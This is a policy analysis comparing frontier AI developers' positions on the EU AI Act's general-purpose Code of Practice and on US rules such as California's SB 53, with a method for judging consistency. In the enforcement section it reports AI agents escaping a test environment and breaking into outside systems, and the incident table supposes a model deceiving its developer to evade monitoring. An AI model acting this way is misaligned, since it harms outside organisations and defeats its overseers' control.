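# Did frontier AI developers take consistent positions in the EU and the US in 2025?

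## The choices developers faced in Brussels and Washington in 2025

In 2025 the European Union was putting binding rules for the most capable AI models into effect, and it offered developers a voluntary code of practice as a way to comply. The United States had no general law on AI. Its government invited companies to say what policy they wanted, while Congress argued over whether states should be free to regulate AI. Seven American developers of these models had a stake in both places: OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta (Llama) and xAI (Grok). The question is whether what they accepted in Brussels was consistent with what they requested in Washington and the state capitals.

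The EU already had an AI law in 2025, so developers could only choose how to show that they complied with it. In the US, the rules were still open to argument, and developers could ask for strict ones, light ones or none.

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, mostly regulates particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A separate part covers general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. Its duties fall on the provider, roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that these duties apply wherever the provider is located. An American developer can therefore avoid them only by keeping its models off the EU market.

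Every provider must draw up technical documentation, inform the companies that build products on its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Providers whose models pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). All these duties apply whether or not a provider signs any voluntary commitment.

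The Act is vague, though, about how providers should meet these duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is meant to explain this. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), describes it as non-binding guidance on technical implementation. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code, which came out on 10 July 2025, after the legal deadline of 2 May. The Commission wanted existing providers to sign before 1 August, so companies had about three weeks with the final text.

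The Code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter supplies a standard form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter sets out practical steps for the copyright policy. Both apply to all providers. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, and it is by far the most demanding. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists among the chapter's commitments a written safety framework, a report to the regulator before each release and quick notice of serious incidents.

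According to the European Commission, a company that signs the Code takes on no new legal duties, but can point to the Code as evidence that it is meeting its existing ones. The Commission then concentrates on checking whether the company keeps to the Code. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission also promised signatories more predictability and less paperwork. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, said that during the first year it would treat a signatory that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. In the trade press, Bertuzzi (2025) went further, writing in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

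A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties as one that does, but a harder time proving that it meets them. The European Commission requires it to demonstrate compliance by "other adequate means", report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are enough. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the Code. Non-signatories may also get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about what they are doing. A company that opts out of one chapter loses the benefits of the Code for the duties that chapter covers.

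A signature is therefore somewhat weak evidence of what a company believes, because signing was the easier way to comply with a law that applied anyway, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. Still, someone with authority to bind the company had to sign the form, and signing came with public commitments that regulators could check. A refusal is stronger evidence in one respect, because the company gave up the advantages of signing without escaping any legal duty.

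### Who signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter but not the Transparency or Copyright chapters. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign (MLex, *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice*, 2025). Kroet noted in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) that the Act would still bind Meta.

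The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 26 signatories as of 4 August 2025, with xAI in a separate note underneath. By April 2026 it listed 28, including two newcomers, the German image-model company Black Forest Labs and the French software firm LINAGORA. The latest version, as it stood on 9 September 2026, lists only 21. Eight of the original signatories are no longer listed, among them Accexible, Lawise and Humane Technology, while Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA and AI Studio Delta have been added.

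The Commission does not explain the departures on the page. The companies may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed firms with no general-purpose model of their own. Among the frontier developers, the five full signatories are still listed, the note about xAI has not changed, and Meta is still missing. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, described the same line-up at the end of July 2026.

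A company's name on the list does not always mean that it accepted all three chapters. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* that Aleph Alpha, a German company that had moved away from building frontier models, planned to sign only the Transparency and Copyright chapters. The main list nevertheless includes it without qualification, probably because the third chapter is optional for companies without systemic-risk models. But if one of the five large developers had left out a chapter that applied to its models, the Commission would presumably have said so, as it did with xAI.

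In 2026 Meta signed a separate EU code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content, and the European Commission lists Meta among the prominent signatories. That code concerns a different article of the AI Act, so signing it did not change Meta's refusal to sign the general-purpose Code.

### How enforcement stands

A company deciding in July 2025 knew that the duties for general-purpose models would apply to new models from 2 August 2025, while models already on the market by that date had until 2 August 2027 to comply. It also knew that the Commission could not enforce the duties or impose fines until August 2026.

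That date did not change, although in 2026 the EU passed the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendments did not affect the timetable for general-purpose models, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order a provider to reduce risks. In serious cases it can have a model restricted or recalled. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the largest of these companies could be fined billions of euros.

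The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. In September, a Commission spokesman answering a question about OpenAI's agents said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with actual incidents.

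In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into the systems of three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to the account of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and formal requests followed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed that requests had gone out but did not name the recipients. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these cases, because it has a research exemption and the models were still in testing.

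Both companies are full signatories, but signing evidently did not exempt them from formal questions once something had gone wrong, so any leniency signatories received in the first year had limits. The enforcement steps reported so far are requests for information, the mildest of the AI Office's powers, although a company can be fined for answering one inaccurately.

### Washington and the states

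The US had no counterpart to the AI Act in 2025. General laws on consumer protection, discrimination and product liability applied to AI, and some states had passed their own AI laws. The federal government tested frontier models only by agreement with their developers, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report safety-test results to the government.

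Three days later he signed a new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which called for an AI Action Plan. The White House science office invited public comments on the plan until 15 March 2025, and the White House later published more than 10,000 of them, from companies, universities, state and local governments and private citizens. The comments from AI developers (the White House submissions, for short) are the best single record of what each wanted from the new administration. However, they were not binding, and they show what companies chose to tell a government that had already signalled its dislike of regulation in the order's title. The plan was published on 23 July, during the three weeks when companies were deciding about the Code.

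The largest dispute was over preemption, which means a federal law overriding state laws on the same matter. Developers often complain that fifty states could produce fifty sets of rules. Congress can preempt state rules by replacing them with a federal standard, which still gives developers duties, or by blocking them and putting nothing in their place. A company that asks for "one national standard" may mean either, so it is unclear from the phrase alone whether the company wants more regulation or less.

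On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI, without setting any federal safety rules for AI. Senate rules allow budget bills to include only provisions that affect federal spending or revenue, so Republican senators rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband funding. Two of them, Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for matters such as child safety. Blackburn abandoned the compromise within a day or so and moved to strike the whole clause. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

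That margin understates support for the idea, because Cruz, its chief advocate in the Senate, also voted to remove it once he had clearly lost.

States continued to legislate after the moratorium was dropped. In September, California's legislature passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, requirements similar to parts of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Of the binding American AI safety bills on which developers had taken positions, it was the first to become law, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

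Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed again. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In it he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome, and threatened the states concerned with the loss of some broadband money. He also asked for a draft federal law that would preempt state rules, with exceptions for child safety and some other areas. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remained law.

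Federal policy towards the developers themselves has continued to rely on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with the White House on a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that includes independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took this as a sign that the US would stick with self-regulation.

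### Timeline

| Date | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | US | Comments on the AI Action Plan close |
| 2 May 2025 | EU | The legal deadline for the Code passes without a final text |
| 22 May 2025 | US | The House passes a ten-year state moratorium |
| 1 July 2025 | US | The Senate strikes the moratorium, 99–1 |
| 10 July 2025 | EU | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 18 July 2025 | EU | Meta announces that it will not sign |
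| 23 July 2025 | US | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan |
| 1 August 2025 | EU | The Commission names the first 26 signatories, and xAI for one chapter |
| 2 August 2025 | EU | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 29 September 2025 | US | Governor Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 11 December 2025 | US | President Trump signs the executive order on state AI laws |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
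| 24 August 2026 | EU | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 2 August 2027 | EU | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |

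## How to judge whether two positions are inconsistent

A developer can sign the EU Code and oppose an AI bill in California without contradicting itself. Whether the two positions are inconsistent depends on what the two texts required, what else the company could have done in each place, and what reasons it gave.

Minefee and Yue (2025), in *Taking a stand while abroad?*, define consistency as an "identical or similar response" to the same issue across countries. Their definition concerns multinational companies that take public stands on matters such as racism or gay rights. They expect such a company to act alike at home and abroad because these stands express its values, which change slowly. They distinguish this from corporate political activity, meaning attempts to influence governments in the company's favour. Lobbying over AI rules is mostly corporate political activity. It may reflect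 a fixed interest, which can call for different responses when the choices differ.

We therefore adapt the definition and call two positions consistent if the company took the same side on substantially the same requirement, for reasons that can all be true at once. Taking different sides is a reason to look further, but does not by itself establish inconsistency.

### The procedure

The first step is to identify a narrow requirement that a company can support or oppose, such as reporting a serious incident to a public authority within fifteen days. "AI regulation" and "transparency" are too broad.

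The next step is to find out what the company did about that requirement in each place, and what it argued. Acts include signing, refusing to sign, testifying for a bill or asking a governor to veto it. Arguments may be factual (fifteen days is too short to find the cause of an incident) or normative (states should leave the matter to Congress). Noting acts and arguments separately helps, because a company can do the same thing in two places for contradictory reasons. General statements of support for responsible AI do not count as positions. *Walking the CSR Talk in Politics*, by He, Henisz and colleagues, examines how far firms' rhetoric matches their lobbying. The comparison here is instead between two positions of one company on substantially the same requirement, taken in different jurisdictions or before different audiences.

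Comparing two positions first requires knowing what would have happened if the company had said no. The AI Act's binding duties would still have applied in the EU, whereas a defeated bill in California would have left no duty. The pair then falls into one of four classes.

| Class | When it applies | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The company takes the same side in both places, and its reasons are compatible | A developer accepts fifteen-day incident reporting in the EU and asks California to adopt it, telling both that authorities need early warning |
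| Explained difference | The company takes different sides, but a difference in the options, the rules or the dates accounts for this, and its reasons are compatible | A developer accepts reporting to one EU office and opposes a state bill under which it would report the same incident to three agencies |
| Argument reversal | The company asserts to one audience a factual or normative claim that it denied to another, without explaining the change | A developer tells the Commission that fifteen days is ample and tells California legislators that nobody could report so fast |
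| Insufficient evidence | The company's position in one place is missing or too vague, or its acts differ and nothing shows why | A developer signs the EU code and never comments on the California bill |

If a pair of positions fits both argument reversal and another class, it counts as an argument reversal. For example, a developer that supports reporting in both the EU and the US but makes incompatible claims about it has reversed its argument, even though it took the same action in both places.

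"Explained difference" is the easiest class to misuse, because a clever reader can find some difference between any two laws. The difference must have existed when the company made its choice, and it must be relevant to the requirement in question. The company's other behaviour should also fit the explanation. For example, a developer might oppose incident reporting in California on the ground that the federal government should handle it. If the developer also opposes a federal bill with the same duty, the explanation fails, and the pair is reclassified as "insufficient evidence" unless the developer's claims directly contradict each other.

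A case also counts as "insufficient evidence" if a company acts differently in two comparable situations and gives no reason. This is a weakness of the scheme because it is lenient towards companies that say little. But calling the case a reversal would mean attributing to the company an argument it never made.

### An example with invented costs

A hypothetical developer cares only about keeping its compliance costs down. Having no rule costs it 0, signing the Code costs 4, and proving compliance another way costs 6. These figures are invented, and the units do not matter.

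In the EU, a developer cannot avoid compliance costs, because the AI Act applies whether or not it signs the code of practice. Complying costs it 4 if it signs and 6 if it doesn't, so it signs. In California, legislators are still debating a bill with much the same duties. The developer would pay, say, 4 again if the bill passes and 0 if it fails, so the same preference for lower costs leads it to oppose the bill.

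The size of the gap between 4 and 6 is made up, but its direction has some basis. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, non-signatories can expect more questions from the AI Office, including about changes they make to their models throughout the models' lifecycle. The Commission wanted signatures, so it had a reason to stress the difference.

Suppose instead that signing the code carries a burden of 7, perhaps because one chapter conflicts with how the developer collects training data. Proving compliance another way still carries a burden of 6, so the developer refuses to sign. It opposes the California bill as before. Both this developer and the one that signed would prefer no rule, although someone comparing them might well call this one more hostile to regulation. A developer of this kind signs whenever signing is less burdensome than the alternative, and those two burdens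 don't show whether it would have voted for the AI Act.

Companies can also sign chapter by chapter. Suppose the cost of 7 for signing everything consists of 2 for the Safety and Security chapter and 5 for the other two chapters together, while proving compliance another way costs 3 for each of those two parts. Signing nothing then costs 6, but signing only the safety chapter costs 2 + 3 = 5. A developer that only wants to minimize compliance costs would therefore become a partial signatory.

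Real companies also care about things like their reputation, their rivals and the risks of their own technology, but the example gives a baseline. If a company did only what this cost-minimiser would have done, its behaviour is not evidence of principle or hypocrisy. Stronger evidence has to come from behaviour that is harder to explain by differences in compliance costs between the EU and the US.

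### Argument reversal

The cost of a rule varies from place to place, so a developer that wants to minimise its costs has a good reason to sign up to a rule in one place and lobby against it in another. But many other facts about a rule are the same everywhere. If publishing a safety framework helps attackers, it does so whether the EU or California requires it. The developer therefore has no good reason to believe that publication is dangerous in one place and harmless in the other.

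A reversal therefore shows that the company either chose at least one argument for its persuasive effect or changed its mind without saying so. It does not show which of the two claims the company believes, or that the company was insincere about the policy itself, since people often use bad arguments for conclusions they sincerely hold. The cause may even be carelessness, if the Brussels and Washington offices do not read each other's submissions.

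The claims must also contradict each other. "We can report within fifteen days" and "fifteen days is too short for start-ups" may both be true. A company that says the first only in Brussels and the second only in Sacramento is changing its emphasis to suit the audience, which deserves mention but is not a reversal of its position.

### Unforced support

Unforced support means backing a binding rule where no law yet requires the company to follow it. The developer in the example would not do this, because its cost would rise from 0 to 4. A company that does probably cares about something other than its immediate compliance costs.

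A company could support a rule for the sake of public safety, but it could also have less flattering reasons. If it already does what the rule requires, perhaps because of EU law, it pays little extra, and the burden falls mainly on competitors that do not. *The “Problem of Preferences”* (Broockman 2012) describes a similar argument by the political scientist Peter Swenson about American employers and the welfare state. Swenson argued that large firms that already paid for pensions and other benefits stood to gain from public schemes because their smaller rivals did not have the same costs.

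A developer may also support a law because it fears a stricter one. Suppose a strict bill that would cost the developer 8 has an even chance of passing, but a mild bill that would cost it 3 is certain to pass instead if the developer backs it. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.5 × 8 = 4, so a developer that wants to minimise its costs will campaign for the mild bill, even though it would prefer no binding rule. If the chance of the strict bill passing falls below three in eight, the expected cost of doing nothing falls below 3 and the developer stops supporting the mild bill. A company that backs a federal law with preemption may be making the same calculation about stricter state laws.

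Broockman describes an example of this from outside AI, the passage in 1965 of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly. In 1962 John Byrnes, the senior Republican on the House committee in charge, had urged his colleagues to say that such a programme was unnecessary. After the Democrats' landslide in 1964 made some version of it almost certain, he proposed a voluntary federal insurance plan. Byrnes later admitted that he had not thought the plan was warranted as policy. He wanted Republicans to have an alternative with which to attack the government's bill. The committee's chairman, Wilbur Mills, then astonished him by adding the plan to the bill, and it became what is now Medicare Part B. Anyone who looked only at Byrnes's 1965 proposal would think he supported federal health insurance for the elderly.

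Broockman concludes that researchers should trace what an actor says over time and to different audiences rather than trust any single statement, even a private one. For AI developers, this means that support for a bill counts for more if it came while the bill could still easily fail than if it came once passage looked certain. It also matters whether the company supported the bill as it stood or asked for weaker terms in return.

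Broockman gives other reasons why actors misstate their preferences. Some offer support to get access to negotiations. A company might sign the Code, for example, partly to join the Signatory Taskforce that its signatories have formed. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, which the European Commission describes as helping to apply the Code coherently. Other actors exaggerate their opposition to a proposal they could accept, hoping for concessions. So a developer's public statements may overstate either its support or its objections.

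Scholars disagree about how much the method can establish. Swenson treated employers' statements of support in private meetings as evidence that the support was sincere. Broockman answers that private statements can also be strategic, but he relies on Byrnes's own memoranda and recollections to confirm his reading. Outsiders rarely have such records for recent lobbying, so conclusions about AI developers' motives in 2025 have to be weaker than his.

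### Different messages within one country

Comparing what a company tells two audiences in the same country rules out the difference between EU and US law as an explanation for any inconsistency. For example, a developer might tell the White House that a reporting duty would cripple American firms, but tell California legislators that the same duty is easy to meet.

Broockman applies this test to Mills. In September 1964, Mills told a Kiwanis convention that Medicare was necessary and would pass. In November 1965, he toured chambers of commerce in Arkansas and claimed credit for many of the laws he had steered through Congress that year, but not for Medicare, the largest of them. Broockman classes the Kiwanis and Lions clubs as elderly audiences, but they are general service clubs with many businesspeople among their members, so the contrast may be less sharp than he suggests. Even if the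 contrast holds, it shows what Mills thought businesspeople wanted to hear, not what he wanted himself. Broockman accepts that scholars are still unsure why Mills expanded the programme.

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models when two listeners can believe a speaker whose claims they cannot verify and whose claims do not themselves change his payoff. The speaker knows which of two situations is true. Each listener chooses an action based on what she believes, and the speaker's payoff is the sum of what he gets from the two actions. A listener he talks to in private can believe him only if he would not gain by lying to her in either situation, whereas listeners he addresses together can believe him only if lying would not raise his total payoff in either situation.

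Imagine a developer that knows whether a reporting rule is cheap or burdensome. It would like legislators to think the rule burdensome, so that they soften it, and investors to think it cheap. Neither group should believe what it hears in private, because the developer would say the same thing in either case. The following payoffs are again invented:

| True situation | Gain from honesty with legislators | Gain from honesty with investors | Total in public |
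|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is cheap | −3 | +5 | +2 |
| The rule is burdensome | +4 | −2 | +2 |

In public, the developer does better by being honest in both situations, so both groups can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, because each audience keeps the speaker honest with the other. But if the developer lost 6 with legislators, instead of 3, by admitting that the rule is cheap, the total in the first row would be −1, and the groups could not believe its public claims either.

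Public statements are not always more reliable than private ones, because an audience can make people less honest. Farrell and Gibbons mention treaty negotiations, which might turn into empty posturing if every statement were public. A company that expects its submissions to be published has a reason to avoid flat contradictions, and being vague is an easy way to avoid them. Most vague submissions fall into the "insufficient evidence" category.

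A developer can tell Congress and a state legislature different things without contradicting itself. Only Congress can make one rule for the whole country, so a developer may reasonably support a reporting duty in a federal bill and oppose it in a state bill, as long as it really does support the federal duty. Inconsistency is easiest to judge when the two messages are about the same bill, or when they contain factual claims whose truth doesn't depend on the level of government.

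### Common errors

A signature need not be an endorsement, as the invented example shows, but it isn't meaningless either. *Soft law engagements and hard law preferences*, a study of companies that joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary pledge on corporate responsibility, finds that they lobbied the EU for stricter rules than non-signatory companies and industry associations did, but for less strict rules than non-business groups wanted. Companies that sign voluntary commitments may therefore be somewhat more supportive of regulation on average. But the Code, unlike the Global Compact, offers a way to comply with a binding law, and an average is a poor guide to any one company.

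Another mistake is to treat a trade association's view as the view of each member. Members often disagree. Volkswagen, Ford and Volvo, for example, supported the EU's proposed 2035 ban on combustion engines while car-industry associations lobbied against it. But a company may also want its association to speak for it. *Collective irresponsibility* (Toenshoff, 2026) argues that firms use associations to take publicly unpopular positions in order to protect their own reputations. An association's letter is therefore a reason to look for a member's own position, but it doesn't establish that position unless the member signs the letter or repeats its content in its own name.

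Comparing a whole law with one chapter of the Code can also make consistent positions look inconsistent. The Code's safety chapter and a state bill may both require a published safety framework, while the bill also lets private citizens sue. A developer that signs the chapter and opposes the bill may object only to the lawsuits. The comparison has to be between the two framework requirements. If the developer never addressed the bill's framework requirement separately, its opposition to the whole bill is weak evidence that it opposes that requirement.

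Dates matter because both texts and companies' views change. A complaint about a draft is weak evidence of a company's view of the final version. A signature from 2025 covers only the 2025 version of the Code, since the Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any updated text. If a developer opposed a duty in March and accepted it in September, the likely explanations include new evidence, a revised text and a law that had become unavoidable, and the order of events helps to distinguish them. The timing of Byrnes's plan, just after the 1964 election, strongly suggested that it was tactical, but only his own papers and recollections confirmed it.

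Lastly, silence does not show whether a developer supports or opposes a law. Lobbying costs money and is worth paying for only if it might change the outcome. If, again with invented figures, a law would cost a developer 4 and opposing it would reduce its chance of passing by ten percentage points, lobbying would save 0.4 on average. If lobbying costs 0.5, the developer keeps quiet, although it would prefer to have no law. A developer that favoured the law might keep quiet for the same reason. The Code also had no deadline for signing, so a company missing from the list in August 2025 might not have decided yet. A company that announced its refusal to sign, however, had taken a position.

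## Which EU and US rules ask for the same thing

SB 53 is the closest American counterpart to the Code's Safety and Security chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments and several technical appendices. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) covers many of the same topics but is much shorter and leaves more to the developer. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), SB 53 adopts key elements of a report by a group of experts in California.

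Two requirements match fully if both texts require substantially the same act, so that a developer who accepts one and opposes the other should explain why. They match partly if one text requires more than the other, or requires the act only under certain conditions. Only the shared part can then form a matched pair. If only one text contains the duty, there is no match.

### Which models and risks the two texts cover

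SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning. Most of the law's duties fall only on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The EU threshold may cover more companies than the Code's drafters wanted. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote, in a statement in the online edition of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold. The complaint that rules cover too many smaller companies is therefore stronger against the EU's rules than against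 California's.

The rules also differ in the risks they cover. Signatories of the chapter must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. They must also look for others, such as risks to fundamental rights. SB 53 covers only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. SB 53 does not list manipulation, so California has no equivalent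 rule against which to compare a developer's view on assessing it.

### The written safety framework

Both texts require a developer to write down how it manages its models' most serious risks, follow that document, and review it at least once a year. No other safety requirement matches fully.

The required contents overlap heavily. Both documents must define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, describe the safeguards that apply when a model reaches them, and assign responsibility within the company. The Code also requires developers to forecast when their models will pass the next risk tier. SB 53's additional requirements include describing how the developer manages risks from models it uses only internally and how it takes account of national and international standards.

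METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template framework based mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53 (METR, 2025). METR warns that the template may not fully comply, but the template suggests that a company could write one document for both places. A developer that already has a framework for the EU should then be able to produce one for SB 53 at little extra cost.

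The Code goes further than SB 53 on what happens after the assessment. Signatories may develop, release or use a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. If the risks are not acceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary hold it back or withdraw it. SB 53 has no such rule. It requires the developer to describe how it reviews its assessments when deciding on a release, but lets the developer set the standard. The developer must comply with its own framework, however, so any promise it makes there not to release a dangerous model is enforceable.

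Signatories of the Code also choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, so this difference is smaller than it looks. But they must justify those criteria to the AI Office, and the chapter calls for "state-of-the-art" methods throughout.

### Publication

Critics of OpenAI's proposal to treat the Code as compliance with state law argued that SB 53 requires publication outright, while the Code requires it only where necessary. The wording of both texts supports this. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework on its website. The Code requires signatories to publish only summaries of their framework and model reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks".

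The Code does not define "necessary". One could argue that publication is nearly always necessary because outside experts nearly always help to find risks. A company could reply that the AI Office already has the full documents and does not need the public's help. The chapter requires readers to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which favours the broader reading but does not settle the question. It also exempts signatories from publishing a report on a model that is about as safe as one they have already assessed.

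SB 53 also lets a developer redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must then describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. For each new or substantially modified model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, but it need not publish the assessments themselves. A system card, the document that many developers already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information.

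The Code requires developers to disclose much more to regulators in confidence than SB 53 does. Signatories give the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. By the time they release a model, they normally also submit a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The report includes all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For their most capable models, signatories generally update the report every six months. California receives nothing comparable before a release. Its Office of Emergency Services gets summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

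A company could accept the Code but oppose publication under SB 53 because it trusts a regulator, but not the public, with sensitive details. That would explain the difference, unless the company had already published the same details voluntarily. The California legislature found that the major developers had made publishing such frameworks an industry practice, though not all of them reported enough. If a developer already publishes its framework, an objection to publication in principle would be hard to believe, but it could still object to being legally bound by what it publishes.

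### Incident reporting

SB 53 and the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice both include a 15-day reporting deadline, but for different events. Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The EU chapter sets four deadlines, depending on the type of harm. Each runs from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved. The table applies both texts to invented cases.

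| Case | Deadline under the Code | Deadline under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A model causes serious and irreversible disruption to a power grid, with $100 million of damage and no injuries | 2 days | No report required |
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | 5 days | No report required |
| A developer loses control of a model, which causes one death, and the danger has passed | 10 days | 15 days |
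| A model seriously damages a user's mental health, with no loss of control | 15 days | No report required |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test, which makes a catastrophe materially more likely but has not yet caused harm | No report required | 15 days |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. SB 53 treats theft of the weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The Code requires a report on any serious cybersecurity breach that involves the model or is reasonably suspected to involve it. However, SB 53 covers dangerous deception by a model before anyone is harmed. The Code treats an event that could have become a serious incident as a "near miss", which signatories must take into account in their risk assessments but need not report separately.

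The Code also requires more after the initial report. Signatories must send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report analyzing its causes within 60 days of resolving it. SB 53 requires only a short, plain description of the incident and lets developers amend it later.

A developer could reasonably call the Code's deadlines for reporting incidents too short and those of SB 53 acceptable. It would be harder to defend accepting the Code's deadlines while objecting to SB 53's, except for SB 53's 24-hour rule. A company that accepted incident reporting in the EU but opposed any such duty in California could not justify the difference on grounds of confidentiality, because California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and the Code relies on the AI Act's confidentiality rules. The company would need another reason, such as a preference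 for a federal authority.

### Outside evaluation and the security of model weights

For outside evaluation and model security, the Code sets a standard, while SB 53 requires the developer to describe what it does.

Signatories must test a model themselves and also have qualified, independent evaluators test it. They can skip the independent tests if the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if they searched early and found no one suitable. The evaluators need adequate time and access, and the chapter gives 20 business days as an appropriate length for most tests. After release, signatories must also give independent researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards.

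SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties in its framework, and to state how far they were involved in its report on each new model, but it does not require anyone to hire an evaluator. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. A company that objected to audits in the summer of 2025 may therefore have been objecting to a requirement that was no longer in SB 53 by September.

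Signatories' security must at least withstand ten experienced hackers who have several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no inside access. Signatories must also guard against insider threats, including AI models copying themselves. An appendix lists measures such as a register of every copy of the weights, strong encryption, and background checks on staff who could get access to unreleased weights. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The security commitment no longer applies once the developer makes the weights public.

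SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased model weights, and then to follow the practices it describes. A developer with weak practices would comply if it described them honestly and followed them. A developer could therefore support this part of SB 53 and still object to the Code's appendix as too prescriptive. But if it had accepted the appendix, it could hardly call California's rule a technical burden.

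### Whistleblowers

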